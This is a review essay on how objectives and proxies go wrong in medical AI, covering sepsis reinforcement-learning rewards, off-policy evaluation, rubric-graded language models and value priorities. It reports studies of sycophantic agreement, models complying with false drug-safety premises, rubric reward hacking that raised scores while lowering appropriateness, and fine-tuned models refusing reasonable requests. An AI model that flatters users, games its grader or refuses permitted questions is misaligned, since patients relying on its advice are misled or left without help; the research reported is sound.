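|---|---|---|---|
| Large volume | 6 | 7 | 70% |
| Moderate volume | 9 | 8 | 80% |

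If each point of improvement adds one point of reward, the reward is 4 − 1 = 3 for the large volume and 1 + 1 = 2 for the moderate volume. The algorithm therefore recommends the large volume, although it leads to ten more deaths per 100 patients. The survival reward is 40 for the large volume and 60 for the moderate volume, so with that reward the algorithm recommends the moderate volume.

If the reward also adds *w* points for survival and subtracts *w* for death, the totals are 3 + 0.4*w* for the large volume and 2 + 0.6*w* for the moderate one. The combined reward therefore favours the moderate volume only if *w* is above 5. Developers have to choose *w*, and in a real hospital they wouldn't know this threshold.

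Published reward weights can imply odd clinical judgements. *Agentifying Patient Dynamics within LLMs through Interacting with Clinical World Model* (2026), a project on sepsis treatment with language models, gives +15 for survival and −15 for death. It subtracts 0.125 for each point of increase in SOFA, and 2 × tanh(rise) for a rise in lactate. Because tanh levels off at 1, the lactate penalty never exceeds 2 points per step. But a rise of just 1 mmol/L subtracts about 1.5 points, as much as a 12-point rise in SOFA, which is half the scale. Few intensive care doctors are likely to consider those two changes equally bad.

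*medDreamer* (2025) uses a reward of the same form, with weights set by clinicians. This is better than leaving the weights to programmers, but clinicians can also disagree about them. Zhao (2026), in *The Evidence Ladder for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, recommends testing different reward definitions as a main analysis. Zhao argues that if small changes in the weights lead to very different policies, the study has found a problem with its reward and has not identified a best treatment.

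### Estimating a policy's value without using it

Researchers estimate a new policy's value from patients whom doctors treated under the old one. A common method, weighted importance sampling, gives patient *i* the weight

ρᵢ = product over all steps of (probability of the action under the new policy ÷ its probability under the doctors' policy)

and estimates the value as

Σ ρᵢ*R*ᵢ ÷ Σ ρᵢ,

where *R*ᵢ is the patient's total reward. If the new policy always recommends a single action, a patient whose doctors departed from it even once gets a weight of zero.

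Evaluating a new policy only on patients whose doctors made the same decisions throughout quickly shrinks the usable data. If the policy agrees with doctors on 70% of decisions, independently each time, it will match all 14 decisions, about the average length of a patient's record in the AI Clinician study, for only 0.7¹⁴, or 0.7%, of patients. That is 26 patients out of 3,855. In *Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare*, Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues (2019) report a real sepsis policy for which a cohort of 3,855 patients shrank to an effective sample of a few dozen. They conclude that the method is most reliable for refining what doctors already do.

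The patients who remain may also be unusual. Jeter and colleagues noticed that in most of the 500 versions of the AI Clinician, a policy of never giving fluid or vasopressors scored higher than the doctors. Komorowski and colleagues explained that this policy's score comes only from patients who received neither treatment, and that these patients were the healthiest. They argued that the AI Clinician did not benefit from the same bias, because it recommended more vasopressor than doctors gave. The explanation is convincing, but it shows that the evaluation can rank an absurd policy above ordinary care. Komorowski and colleagues had used the same kind of score to choose among their 500 versions, so they may have picked one that benefited from errors in the score.

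Jeter and colleagues built their own version of the AI Clinician, using 5,366 patients who had received both treatments. They reported one patient whose blood pressure stayed dangerously low for hours while the system recommended no treatment. This is weak evidence about the AI Clinician because, as Komorowski and colleagues replied, it comes from a different model and a single patient.

Gottesman and colleagues, who include three of the AI Clinician's developers, warn about confounding by severity. Very sick patients may get fluid earlier and still die more often, so early fluid can look harmful. As with unrecorded frailty, the algorithm can't correct for severity missing from the recorded state, and here the problem arises at every step. The algorithm also picks the action with the highest estimated value in each state, so it tends to select the treatments whose estimated values are most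 inflated by confounding or chance.

Some methods try to account for unrecorded facts. *Proximal Reinforcement Learning* (2021) tests one on simulated sepsis patients, for whom researchers can calculate the right answer, which they can't do with hospital records.

The four-hour intervals can also obscure the order of events. If a patient's blood pressure collapses and then recovers after a doctor gives a vasopressor, all within one interval, the summary can show a vasopressor given to someone with normal blood pressure. Jeter and colleagues raised this problem in 2019, and Frost, Vaidya and Harris (2026) measured its effects in *The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning*. They trained three algorithms to dose insulin in a simulator with 30 virtual diabetes patients. When trained on data grouped into four-hour intervals, all three did worse than the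 policy that had generated the data, but the usual evaluation on past data predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the algorithms achieved. With the original timings, the predictions were fairly accurate. The effect could be a different size in hospitals, because the virtual patients' decision times were random, whereas real doctors act sooner when a patient deteriorates.

### When to start vasopressin

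The most prominent recent study, *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, covers a narrower decision than the AI Clinician did. Patients in septic shock usually get the vasopressor norepinephrine first, and doctors may add a second one, vasopressin, if blood pressure stays low. Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) trained a system on data from 3,608 patients at five California hospitals to decide each hour whether to start vasopressin. They then tested the resulting rule on data from 10,217 patients at 227 other US hospitals.

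The reward combined death in hospital with lactate, blood pressure, SOFA and the norepinephrine dose. The rule recommended starting vasopressin in 87% of the external patients, while doctors had started it in 31%. It also recommended starting vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, a median of 0.20 µg/kg/min compared with 0.37 for doctors. When doctors' decisions matched the rule, the adjusted odds of death were 19% lower (odds ratio 0.81, 95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.91).

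External testing on this scale is a strength, but in the researchers' own checks the association was not statistically significant when they gave every part of the reward equal weight, or when they used two-hour steps. They also calculated an E-value of 1.46, meaning an unrecorded factor could explain the result if it raised both the chance of following the rule and the risk of death by about 46%, or lowered both by a similar ratio. The records did not include the source of the infection or how soon doctors brought it under control, and either could plausibly matter that much.

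Randomised trials suggest a smaller benefit. *ABC’S of AI*, a clinicians' guide to judging such studies, cites a pooled relative risk of death of 0.95 for vasopressin and similar drugs (95% confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04) and calls for caution because the new study's benefit is larger than expected. The comparison is inexact because the trials tested whether to give the drugs, while the rule concerns when to start them. In one trial of 778 patients, described in *Modulation of the Vasopressin System in Distributive and Cardiogenic Shock*, vasopressin did not improve survival overall. Among the less severely ill patients, 35.8% died within 90 days with vasopressin and 46.1% without it. This gives some support to starting early, but subgroup results are often not replicated.

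The reward may partly explain why the rule recommends vasopressin so often. Trials have confirmed that vasopressin reduces the need for norepinephrine, but have not shown that it reduces deaths overall. A reward that includes blood pressure and norepinephrine dose can therefore favour the drug even if it prevents no deaths, much as the SOFA reward favoured the large volume of fluid. Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated a better result for the mortality part of the reward alone, but that estimate has the same confounding because it came from the same records.

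They did not test the rule prospectively, and they say that bedside use requires randomised trials. *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock* describes a trial that assigns hospitals to start vasopressin at a norepinephrine dose of either 0.1 or 0.4 µg/kg/min. The trial should help show whether earlier use is better, but it compares two fixed thresholds and does not test the learned rule.

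Prospective tests are rare in the field. Frost and colleagues reviewed 50 studies, published between 2016 and 2026, that applied reinforcement learning from past data to healthcare. Three evaluated their models in a prospective human trial, two used simulations, and the remaining 45 relied on past data alone.

### What doctors do with the recommendations

Even a correct estimate of a policy's value assumes that doctors follow the policy. Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026), in *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, tested this assumption with a system that ranks 12 combinations of fluid and vasopressor treatment by predicted mortality. On the records of 6,928 patients, the value estimated by importance sampling was higher for the system's recommendations than for the doctors' decisions. This advantage disappeared in complex cases,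 where doctors might want help most, such as those in which the reasonable treatments varied widely.

The researchers then randomised 228 critical care physicians to see different kinds of advice on up to six complex written cases, and a panel of five sepsis experts rated the possible treatments. The physicians chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time without advice and 56.3% of the time with a single recommended treatment, but the difference was not statistically significant. Following every recommendation would have led to an optimal treatment only 31.8% of the time. When the advice was poor, physicians often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, and these adjusted choices were much more likely to be optimal than choices further away.

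This is an encouraging sign that doctors can correct bad advice, at least when they have a couple of minutes per case and know they are in a study. It also means that a policy's value on past data can poorly predict the value of showing it to doctors.

### Learning the reward from clinicians

If developers can't write down a good reward, they might infer one from what doctors do. Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward under which the doctors' observed decisions would have the highest or nearly the highest value. *Learning Preference-Based Objectives from Clinical Narratives for Dynamic Sepsis Treatment* (Tan, Chan and colleagues, 2026) points out that this method traditionally assumes doctors act almost optimally, although their expertise and their hospitals' protocols vary.

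A reward function inferred from doctors' decisions can reflect habits or shortages as if they were goals. If doctors give less treatment at night because few staff are on duty, the inferred reward may favor less treatment at night. Good decisions can also produce a wrong reward when the records omit the reason for them. For example, if doctors withhold fluid from patients with weak hearts but the records don't mention the heart problem, the inferred reward may penalize fluid for everyone in the same recorded state.

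Preference learning asks people to compare courses of treatment instead. If *R*ᵢ and *R*ⱼ are the total rewards for two patients' courses, the usual model says that a reviewer prefers the first with probability

exp(*R*ᵢ) / [exp(*R*ᵢ) + exp(*R*ⱼ)].

If one course of treatment has a reward 2 points higher than another, the predicted probability that a reviewer prefers it is 88%. Training adjusts the reward until these probabilities fit the reviewers' comparisons. This method does not require doctors to have treated patients optimally, but it does require reviewers to recognise the better course.

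Collecting comparisons is expensive, so Tan and colleagues had a language model read hospital discharge summaries and score each patient's course from 1 (rapid death that might have been preventable) to 5 (good recovery). On 150 summaries, the model agreed with clinicians about as well as they agreed with each other. The researchers turned the scores into comparisons, learned a reward from them, and tested it against three common alternatives. The table shows how strongly each reward correlated with outcomes.

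| Reward | Death in hospital | Days free of organ support | Vasopressor dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survival only | −0.64 | 0.38 | −0.15 |
| SOFA, lactate and survival | −0.63 | 0.30 | −0.08 |
| Vital signs and survival | −0.48 | 0.22 | −0.17 |
| Learned from discharge summaries | −0.57 | 0.48 | −0.30 |

The learned reward reflects recovery better than the survival reward does, but it reflects death slightly less well. Many patients might want that tradeoff, since survivors can leave hospital in very different conditions.

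A reward learned from discharge summaries may not lead to better treatment. A discharge summary describes how a patient fared, which depends heavily on how ill they were before treatment. Patients with mild sepsis need little vasopressor and recover well, so the learned reward may be higher for low doses even if the low dose didn't cause the recovery.

Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward and found that patients whose doctors had stayed closer to the learned policy recovered faster. They adjusted for several measures of initial severity and present the results only as associations. But a policy that mostly recommends low doses will differ most from what doctors gave the sickest patients, so it could look good for that reason alone. They also tested a policy that chose doses at random, which showed no consistent pattern, but a policy that always gave low doses would have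 been a stronger comparison.

### Safety limits and staying close to practice

Developers can also forbid what they consider unacceptable, for example by maximising the average reward while keeping the average amount of some harm below a limit. *Interaction-Limited Safe Continuous-Time RL for Dynamical Medical Treatment* (2026) sets a safety threshold for lactate of 8.5 mmol/L. Jeter and colleagues use a definition of septic shock that starts at 2 mmol/L, so a patient could get much worse before reaching the limit. Zhao notes that limits on averages may be inadequate when a rare violation is severe, because many uneventful cases can offset one disaster.

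A penalty is weaker still. The sepsis project that gives 15 points for survival subtracts 10 for breaking treatment guidelines. Survival and death are 30 points apart, so before the final rescaling of the reward, the algorithm gains by breaking a guideline whenever it estimates that doing so raises the probability of survival by more than about 33 percentage points. Confounded data could easily make that estimate wrong. Zhao therefore recommends removing forbidden treatments from the available actions instead of only penalising them. This assumes that clinicians can say in advance which treatments are never acceptable, and that their rule has no justified exceptions.

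The remaining approach keeps the policy close to what doctors already do, for example by maximising

estimated value − α × distance from the doctors' policy.

A larger α allows less departure from practice. The AI Clinician used a simpler version that considered only actions doctors had taken reasonably often. In 513 of its 750 states, doctors had chosen the recommended action more than 5% of the time.

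Keeping a policy close to doctors' usual practice makes its evaluation more reliable, because more patients in the records were treated as the policy recommends. This approach assumes that common practice is reasonably safe, though not that it is optimal. If nearly all doctors give too much fluid, the policy will too. It also doesn't remove confounding, since the records can be as misleading about a common treatment as about a rare one. The vasopressin rule is far from usual practice and would start the drug in nearly three times as many patients as doctors did. This increases the possible gain, but also the part of the policy for which past records offer little evidence.

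## Language models that give clinical advice

Doctors can read the reward formula of a sepsis system and dispute its weights. The objective is harder to specify for a language model that answers medical questions in prose, because an answer can be accurate but frightening, or kind but wrong, and nobody has recorded the one correct reply. These models also reach far more people. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports that over 40 million people a day used ChatGPT for health questions in early 2026. Developers train such models in stages, and each stage uses its own proxy for a good answer.

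### What training rewards

The first stage trains the model to predict the next word in a large collection of text. The loss function is cross-entropy, as in networks that read X-rays, so the loss is low when the model gives a high probability to the word that came next. That word is the label, whether or not the text is accurate. If most web pages about a supplement overstate its benefits, a model that repeats the overstatement has a lower loss than one that corrects it.

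Developers then use preference learning, as in the sepsis work, but here people choose between pairs of answers instead of courses of treatment. They may choose an answer because it is accurate, but also because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model's tendency to agree with users sycophancy. *Helpful, harmless, honest?* describes it as partly helpfulness taken to an extreme, since an answer seems more helpful when it assumes the user is right. *The Patient–AI Relationship in Obsessive–Compulsive and Related Disorders* cites work by Sharma and others, who found sycophancy in five commercial assistants and thought it probably came from how developers train such models. The same paper gives the example of a man who fears he caught HIV from a door handle. A sycophantic model might list unlikely ways this could happen and reassure him, when his treatment depends on learning that the fear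 is unfounded.

Reward models fitted to preferences can also give higher scores to long answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, clinicians' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A longer answer may well contain more useful facts, but a frightened parent has to search through it for the advice they need.

For some questions, developers replace the human choice with a rubric, a checklist of what a good answer should and shouldn't contain. A second language model, the grader, marks each item, and the marks add up to the reward. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) stress in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards are still proxies.

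If a question has one correct answer, such as a risk score, a program can check it. Mahmoud and colleagues note that this has worked very well in mathematics and coding. In medicine, such a check covers only a small part of what makes advice good, because a response that gives the correct score and then dangerous advice still earns the full reward. The check also relies on the answer key being correct.

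### An answer key with errors

MedCalc-Bench is a widely used set of about 11,000 questions. Each question describes a patient in a few paragraphs and asks for a medical score. A numerical answer counts as correct if it is within 5% of the answer key. Older language models helped produce that key. GPT-3.5 matched patients to questions, GPT-4 extracted the relevant facts, and scripts calculated the scores.

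In *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight*, Ye, Tawfik and colleagues (2025) audited the benchmark's answer key and found several kinds of error. In one case, GPT-4 had apparently confused haemoglobin with albumin. One script counted part of a coma score twice. One question asked for a sodium correction meant for patients with high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low.

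To correct the answer key, the researchers had five copies of a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, work out each answer without access to the original answer. The copies could search the web, run code, or reply that the notes didn't contain enough information. The researchers generally kept an answer if at least four copies agreed. By this method, at least 27% of the 1,047 test answers were probably wrong or impossible to calculate.

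Physicians had a much smaller part in the correction. One checked seven answers that an earlier automated audit had flagged and agreed that all seven were wrong. Three then worked out the answers to 50 test cases themselves, with one physician per case. The cases came from those where the old and new keys differed most. The new key matched the physicians' answers in 37 cases and the old key in 10. No physician reviewed the new answers that the researchers later used for training.

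Ye and colleagues then trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on the same 4,593 questions. They rewarded one copy for matching the original answers and the other for matching the corrected ones. Before training, both scored 28% on the physicians' 50 cases. Late in training, the copy rewarded for the original answers averaged 38.4% on those cases, and the copy rewarded for the corrected answers averaged 51.9%.

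This is good evidence that errors in an answer key carry over into the model, but 13.5 percentage points overstates the usual effect. The keys disagreed strongly on the 50 cases used. The gap was 8.7 points across 887 test questions, with Gemini's answers as the standard, and about 1 point on other medical tests. The confidence interval of 10.6 to 16.6 points also looks too narrow for 50 cases. It seems to reflect variation between late stages of training, and the researchers trained only one copy of the model on each key. Part of the gap may come from questions that have no answer, because the corrected key rewarded a model for declining to answer them, while the original key always expected a score.

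The faulty original answer key also lowered the scores of four leading models to between 62.5% and 69.4%, which according to Ye and colleagues understated their accuracy by 16 to 23 points.

### Agreeing with a mistaken request

Acetaminophen and Tylenol are the same drug, so any explanation of why one is safer than the other is false. A patient who believed such an explanation might take full doses of both. In *When helpfulness backfires*, Chen, Gao and colleagues (2025) asked five models for such explanations, using 50 pairs of brand and generic names. Their earlier work had shown that the models could match these names almost perfectly, so ignorance can't explain the results.

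GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied with all 50 requests. Llama3-8B complied with 47, and even the most resistant model, Llama3-70B, refused fewer than half.

Changing the instructions helped a great deal. When the researchers told the models they could refuse, GPT-4 refused 32 requests and GPT-4o refused 31. When the researchers also prompted them to recall the relevant facts first, both refused 47 and gave the correct reason. Under the same instructions, Llama3-70B refused 46, but GPT-4o-mini refused only 31. Llama3-8B began refusing many requests but could not explain what was wrong with them. Chen and colleagues point out that a factual reminder is hard to use in practice, because someone has to know in advance which fact the patient has wrong.

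They also fine-tuned the two smaller models on 300 illogical requests paired with clear refusals. On 100 requests about cancer drugs that were not in the training data, GPT-4o-mini's refusals rose from 12 to 100, and Llama3-8B's from 30 to 99. GPT-4o-mini gave the correct reason in 79 of these refusals, and Llama3-8B in 70. Performance on general and medical knowledge tests hardly changed.

Chen and colleagues' own figures cast doubt on their conclusion that fine-tuning did not make the models refuse too much. Given 20 reasonable requests, the tuned GPT-4o-mini complied with 15 and the tuned Llama3-8B with 12. A patient who is refused a sensible answer may be no better off than one who gets a false answer. The sample is small and all five models are now old, so the rates are weak evidence about current models. The test shows that a model can hold the right fact and still produce the wrong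 answer, a failure that an ordinary knowledge exam would not detect.

### Advice that depends on wording

Two patients with the same symptoms may describe them very differently, one in calm, complete sentences and the other in capitals with spelling mistakes. For a language model, the wording of a message can act as an uncontrolled input variable. It is as hard to remove as a scanner's traces in an X-ray, because the same words also describe the symptoms.

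In *The Medium is the Message*, Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025) rewrote patients' messages in nine ways meant to leave the clinical facts unchanged. They swapped or removed gender, made the tone uncertain or colourful, added exclamation marks, typing errors or extra spaces, and put whole messages in lower case or capitals. The messages came from 61 cancer cases and 147 health questions posted on Reddit. The researchers gave them to GPT-4, two Llama models and a medical model.

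The researchers checked whether each reply advised the patient to manage the problem at home, see a clinician, or get a test or other resource. Models can answer an identical message differently each time, so they subtracted the rate at which the advice changed when they sent the same message again.

| Change to the message | Extra changes in advice on managing at home (percentage points) |
|---|---|
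| Colourful tone | 12.9 |
| Uncertain tone | 9.8 |
| Gender swapped | 7.8 |
| Gender removed | 7.4 |
| Typing errors | 7.0 |
| Extra spaces | 6.4 |
| All capitals | 5.4 |
| Average of all nine changes | 7.3 |

Advice on seeing a clinician changed less, by an average of 2.8 points, and advice on tests and other resources by 3.2 points. More worryingly, the rate at which models switched to recommending home care rose by 4.6 points, and the rate at which they did so wrongly, judged against clinicians' answers, rose by 4.1 points. Women were more likely than men to be wrongly advised to stay at home. Gourabathina and colleagues caution, however, that a particular change in wording may not always push advice the same way.

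In a separate test, changes in gender, spelling and formatting reduced diagnostic accuracy by about 7 points across 1,333 cases, mostly from medical exam questions. The drop was just as large when the model first summarised a conversation with the patient and then diagnosed from the summary. Asking for a summary first may therefore not remove the problem.

Some of these changes may have been clinically relevant. Llama3-8B wrote the versions with a different tone or gender, and although the researchers checked its work, "I might have chest pain" doesn't describe quite the same symptom as "I have chest pain". Gender can also matter for conditions that affect both sexes. One of the Reddit posts asks when a 55-year-old woman with heart flutters needs a drug to prevent strokes, and a standard stroke risk score, CHA₂DS₂-VASc, adds a point for being female. This objection doesn't apply to extra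 spaces or capital letters, which also changed the advice. Clinicians appear to be less affected. MIT News reports that similar changes did not affect their accuracy in follow-up work by the same group, which was then under review.

In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026) rephrased ethical dilemmas for three newer frontier models. Their wider study included GPT 5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. Rewording changed the recommendation in fewer than 9% of cases on average, compared with 3% when they repeated the original text. Deciding who can stay at home is a different task, so we can't tell from these figures whether models have improved. The results suggest that wording still has some effect.

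### Rubrics written by physicians

A rubric lets developers put clinical priorities into training directly. The best-known medical example is OpenAI's HealthBench. *ClinConsensus* (2026), which presents a rival test, reports that 262 physicians wrote HealthBench's 48,562 criteria for 5,000 mostly model-generated conversations. GPT-4.1 grades the answers.

The grader agrees with physicians about as well as physicians agree with each other. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026) repeated part of OpenAI's check and got an agreement score of 0.707, compared with the original 0.709, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But Borgohain and Mariathas found that physicians disagreed with each other on 22.5% of cases, and on 25.8% of those about emergency referrals. The odds of disagreement were more than twice as high when a conversation lacked context or was ambiguous, while genuine medical uncertainty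 made no difference. Better-written cases could therefore help, although missing context and ambiguity explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

*GAPS* (2025) objects that the physicians who wrote and weighted HealthBench's criteria did not state what evidence made one criterion more important than another. It proposes generating criteria from clinical guidelines instead, which would make the reasons easier to trace but also reproduce any gaps in the guidelines.

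Developers can raise a model's scores by using rubrics as rewards in training. *Health-SCORE* (2026) reports gains on HealthBench and on a second medical test with different rubrics. However, a model trained to satisfy one rubric may do well on another without giving better advice.

The usual reward is

Σ *w*ᵢ*s*ᵢ ÷ sum of the positive weights,

where *s*ᵢ is 1 if the answer meets criterion *i* and 0 otherwise, *w*ᵢ is the criterion's weight, and anything the answer should avoid has a negative weight. Suppose a newborn has a fever. Telling the parents to get urgent care is worth 10 points, and ten smaller items, such as how to take a temperature, are worth 3 each. An answer with the urgent advice and two of the smaller items earns 16 points out of 40. An answer that leaves out the urgent advice but includes eight smaller items earns 24.

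*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) found this happening in practice. The study trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's criteria specific to each conversation, the kind used in training. Appropriateness is the score on separate criteria that physicians agreed on and that were kept out of training, such as whether the answer clearly states an emergency referral.

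| Model | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| Before rubric training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on summed points | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on summed points wrote answers four times as long as it had before training. When told only that a baby had a fever, it produced more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. Length alone doesn't seem to be the cause, because shortening answers by 42% left appropriateness about the same. In a test on the untrained model's answers, naming one more concrete item raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by only 0.9.

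The third row shows the paper's proposed remedy. It groups related criteria and gives credit for a group only if the answer meets all of them and does nothing that defeats their purpose, such as delaying urgent care. Meeting minor criteria can no longer make up for a serious omission in the same group, but meeting those in other groups still can, which may be one reason appropriateness stayed well below its original level.

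An AI judge, not clinicians, produced all of these scores. The untrained model wasn't clearly better overall, because its cautious answers left out much of what the rubrics asked for. But two other AI judgements, made without a rubric, also favoured the untrained model over the one trained on summed points, in about 66% and 94% of comparisons.

Mahmoud and colleagues found a second way rubric training can go wrong. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the share of newly credited medical criteria that three stronger models all rejected rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a better grader, it stayed between 15% and 21%. Even with the better grader, judges working without the rubric preferred the untrained model. Training had made the answers more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant, so a better grader can't make up for what the rubric leaves out.

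Rubrics can still be useful for testing. A developer who trains on one set of criteria could hold out another, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* did, and ask clinicians to compare whole answers. Clinicians would probably find this comparison easier than judging the risk models' charts in the prostate cancer study.

### Inferring values from decisions

Even a perfectly accurate model has to favour one value over another when there are two reasonable medical options. Chandak and colleagues studied this with 50 dilemmas, such as whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against their will. A language model drafted the cases, and physicians rejected 60 of the 110 drafts they reviewed. Each case includes two recommendations and the wishes of the patient or someone speaking for them.

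The researchers recorded how each recommendation affects four values: autonomy (respecting the patient's wishes), beneficence (acting in the patient's interest), nonmaleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. A recommendation scores +1 if it promotes a value, −1 if it violates it and 0 if it does neither. The difference between the two recommendations' scores on value *v* is Δᵥ. They then fitted weights *w*ᵥ so that

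log-odds of choosing the first recommendation = Σ *w*ᵥΔᵥ.

Suppose a patient refuses an operation that would probably help. Respecting the refusal promotes autonomy and violates beneficence, and operating does the reverse, so Δ is +2 for autonomy and −2 for beneficence. A decision-maker with a weight of 0.5 on autonomy and 0.1 on beneficence has log-odds of 0.8, which means a 69% chance of respecting the refusal. The method estimates the weights from the decision-maker's choices in all 50 cases.

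To compare decision-makers, the researchers converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%. Each value's share is exp(*w*ᵥ/*T*) divided by the sum of that term over all four values. They set *T* at 0.262 because this best recovered the known priorities of simulated decision-makers. If the other two weights in the example were also 0.1, autonomy's share would be 61% with this setting but 33% with *T* at 1. Because the shares depend on *T*, they are better for comparing decision-makers than as literal measures of how much each value counts.

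Twenty-five US physicians answered every case once, and 12 language models answered each one ten times. Eight of the models had priorities within the range of most individual physicians. The other four, GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity Sonar Pro, gave autonomy a share of 6.1% to 12.8%, compared with 43.7% for the physicians as a group. Every case stated the patient's or family's wishes, which apparently influenced these models much less than they influenced the physicians. OpenAI, which makes GPT 5.2, partly funded the study.

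The shares depend on how people label the cases. When other physicians relabelled them, the top value changed for six of the 12 models, although GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the physicians. The comparison group was small and came mostly from academic hospitals. Patients might have weighed the four values differently from either group.

### The same answer for everyone

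In 24 of these 50 cases, neither recommendation received more than 70% of physicians' votes. A typical model gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in 82% of cases. Models were no less consistent on the cases that divided physicians most.

Suppose physicians split 55 to 45 over a treatment, and 1,000 patients ask for advice. If each patient sees a different physician, about 450 will hear the minority recommendation, but if they all ask the same model, perhaps none will. A patient who asks the model again gets the same recommendation and may mistake it for a second opinion. The explanations may add to this impression, because they usually discussed values on both sides before reaching the same conclusion.

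Recommendations should vary with what patients want, so a consistent model becomes a problem when it applies the same priorities to patients who don't share them. Consistency isn't a fault in itself, because variation doesn't always serve patients. Treatment that depends on which doctor is on duty doesn't necessarily fit the patient's values, and a model that chose at random to match the 55–45 split wouldn't help anyone.

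Using several models could expose patients to more views, since the 12 models differed from each other about as much as the physicians did. But someone would still have to choose the models and decide how to combine their advice. Chandak and colleagues leave open whether the result would be better.

### Steering a model and labelling its values

A more direct approach is to tell the model what the patient values. This differs from making the model agreeable, because in decision analysis a patient has authority over the utilities but not the probabilities. A good adviser would accept that someone fears surgery more than pain without accepting that acetaminophen is safer than Tylenol, which is the same drug.

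A language model's advice can change with its instructions. Harvard Magazine's *AI is Making Medical Decisions — But For Whom?* (2025) describes a case that Isaac Kohane of Harvard Medical School presented, much like that of the 14-year-old boy whose growth hormone level was near the cut-off. GPT-4 recommended growth hormone when prompted to answer as a paediatric endocrinologist, but gave reasons for refusing it when prompted to answer as an insurer's representative.

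Steering a model reliably is harder. Kohane also had three models choose which patient should have priority in each of 200 simulated pairs, and compared their choices with his own. After he gave the models examples of decisions to follow, GPT-4's choices matched his more often, but Claude's matched less often. This was one doctor's informal test of older models. Chandak and colleagues, who include Kohane, conclude from research on general-purpose models that steering is still limited. In their own experiment, reversing the ethical content of a case changed the recommendation only 23% of the time. This suggests that stating different values won't always produce different advice, although the experiment didn't test steering to a patient's wishes.

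Kohane's Human Values Project aims to collect the evidence needed to steer models. It compares models' decisions with those of communities in places such as rural India and cities in China and the United States, and examines whether developers can adjust the models to fit local values. The magazine describes these plans but gives no results. Even a model that matched the majority view in a community could be wrong for an individual patient, so local values could at most be a starting point.

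Some clinicians and researchers have also proposed publishing each clinical model with a label called Values In the Model. The label would state whether the model tends towards aggressive or cautious treatment, for example, and how its choices compare with those of patients, clinicians and insurers on a set of test cases. Developers would also disclose any viewpoint they had deliberately trained into the model. Before buying a model, a hospital could then see that it tends to recommend scans for back pain.

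Chandak and colleagues' results show that researchers can measure some of what such a label would contain. They also suggest that the label should omit a ranking of a model's four values, because the ranking often changed when other physicians labelled the cases. The model's distance from a group of physicians was more stable. The label would have to cover the product patients use, including any hidden instructions, since GPT-4 gave opposite advice depending on whose role it was told to take. It would also need new test cases from time to time, because published ones tend to end up in later models' training data.

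## Trials, audits and legal duties

A Values In the Model label could describe how a model tends to advise, but a hospital also needs to know whether patients do better once staff use the model. There is very little evidence on this. The shortcut results come from stored images, the sepsis treatment policies from old records, and the studies of how doctors respond to advice mostly from written cases. The cost algorithm comes closest to harm observed in patients, because a real hospital used its scores, but nobody measured the effect on patients' health. In the 2026 editorial *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain that researchers have published thousands of medical models but tested very few prospectively.

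### What a trial measures

A prediction can help a patient only if it changes what somebody does. Suppose 1,000 patients with sepsis come to a hospital in a year and an alarm detects 800 of them. Staff already suspect sepsis in 700 of the 800. They act on half of the other 100 alerts, and earlier treatment saves one in ten of those patients, so the alarm saves five lives. A second alarm that detected 900 cases would save no more lives if staff already suspected sepsis in the extra 100. Past records can show that the second alarm is more accurate, but not whether it would save more lives.

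A randomised trial estimates the benefit directly, as

average outcome with the model in use − average outcome without it.

Both averages include patients who triggered no alert and patients whose doctors ignored one. The result therefore reflects the combined effect of the model, alert, staff and available treatments. It also depends on what the model is compared with. Liu and colleagues point out that organisations without a predictive model often use simple manual rules, so a hospital choosing between a model and a checklist needs a trial that compares those two.

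### Trials with patient outcomes

*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review from August 2026, includes two randomised trials of sepsis alerts. One covered 598 emergency patients with sepsis. In the intervention group, a flag appeared in the patient's record and a pharmacist received an automatic message. The median time to antibiotics was 2.3 hours, compared with 3.0 hours under standard care. Patients in the intervention group spent a median of 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5 under standard care.

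The other trial, at a Thai hospital, used a model with an AUROC of 0.93, but the median time from triage to antibiotics fell only from 50 to 46 minutes. Without the alert, 89.0% of septic patients already got antibiotics within three hours, so there was little delay left to remove. Both trials analysed only patients with sepsis, which could make the alerts look more effective than they were if the alerts led doctors to diagnose milder cases.

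The CONCERN early warning system challenges the idea that developers should remove inputs that reflect care. It predicts deterioration from how nurses document their patients, including the comments they add to charts. *Healthcare Process Modeling to Phenotype Clinician Behaviors for Exploiting the Signal Gain* explains this choice by noting that a nurse's concern can justify intervening before vital signs change, but colleagues rarely read these notes. The trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, lists deaths, length of stay, cardiac arrests, unplanned transfers to intensive care and readmissions as outcomes to compare.

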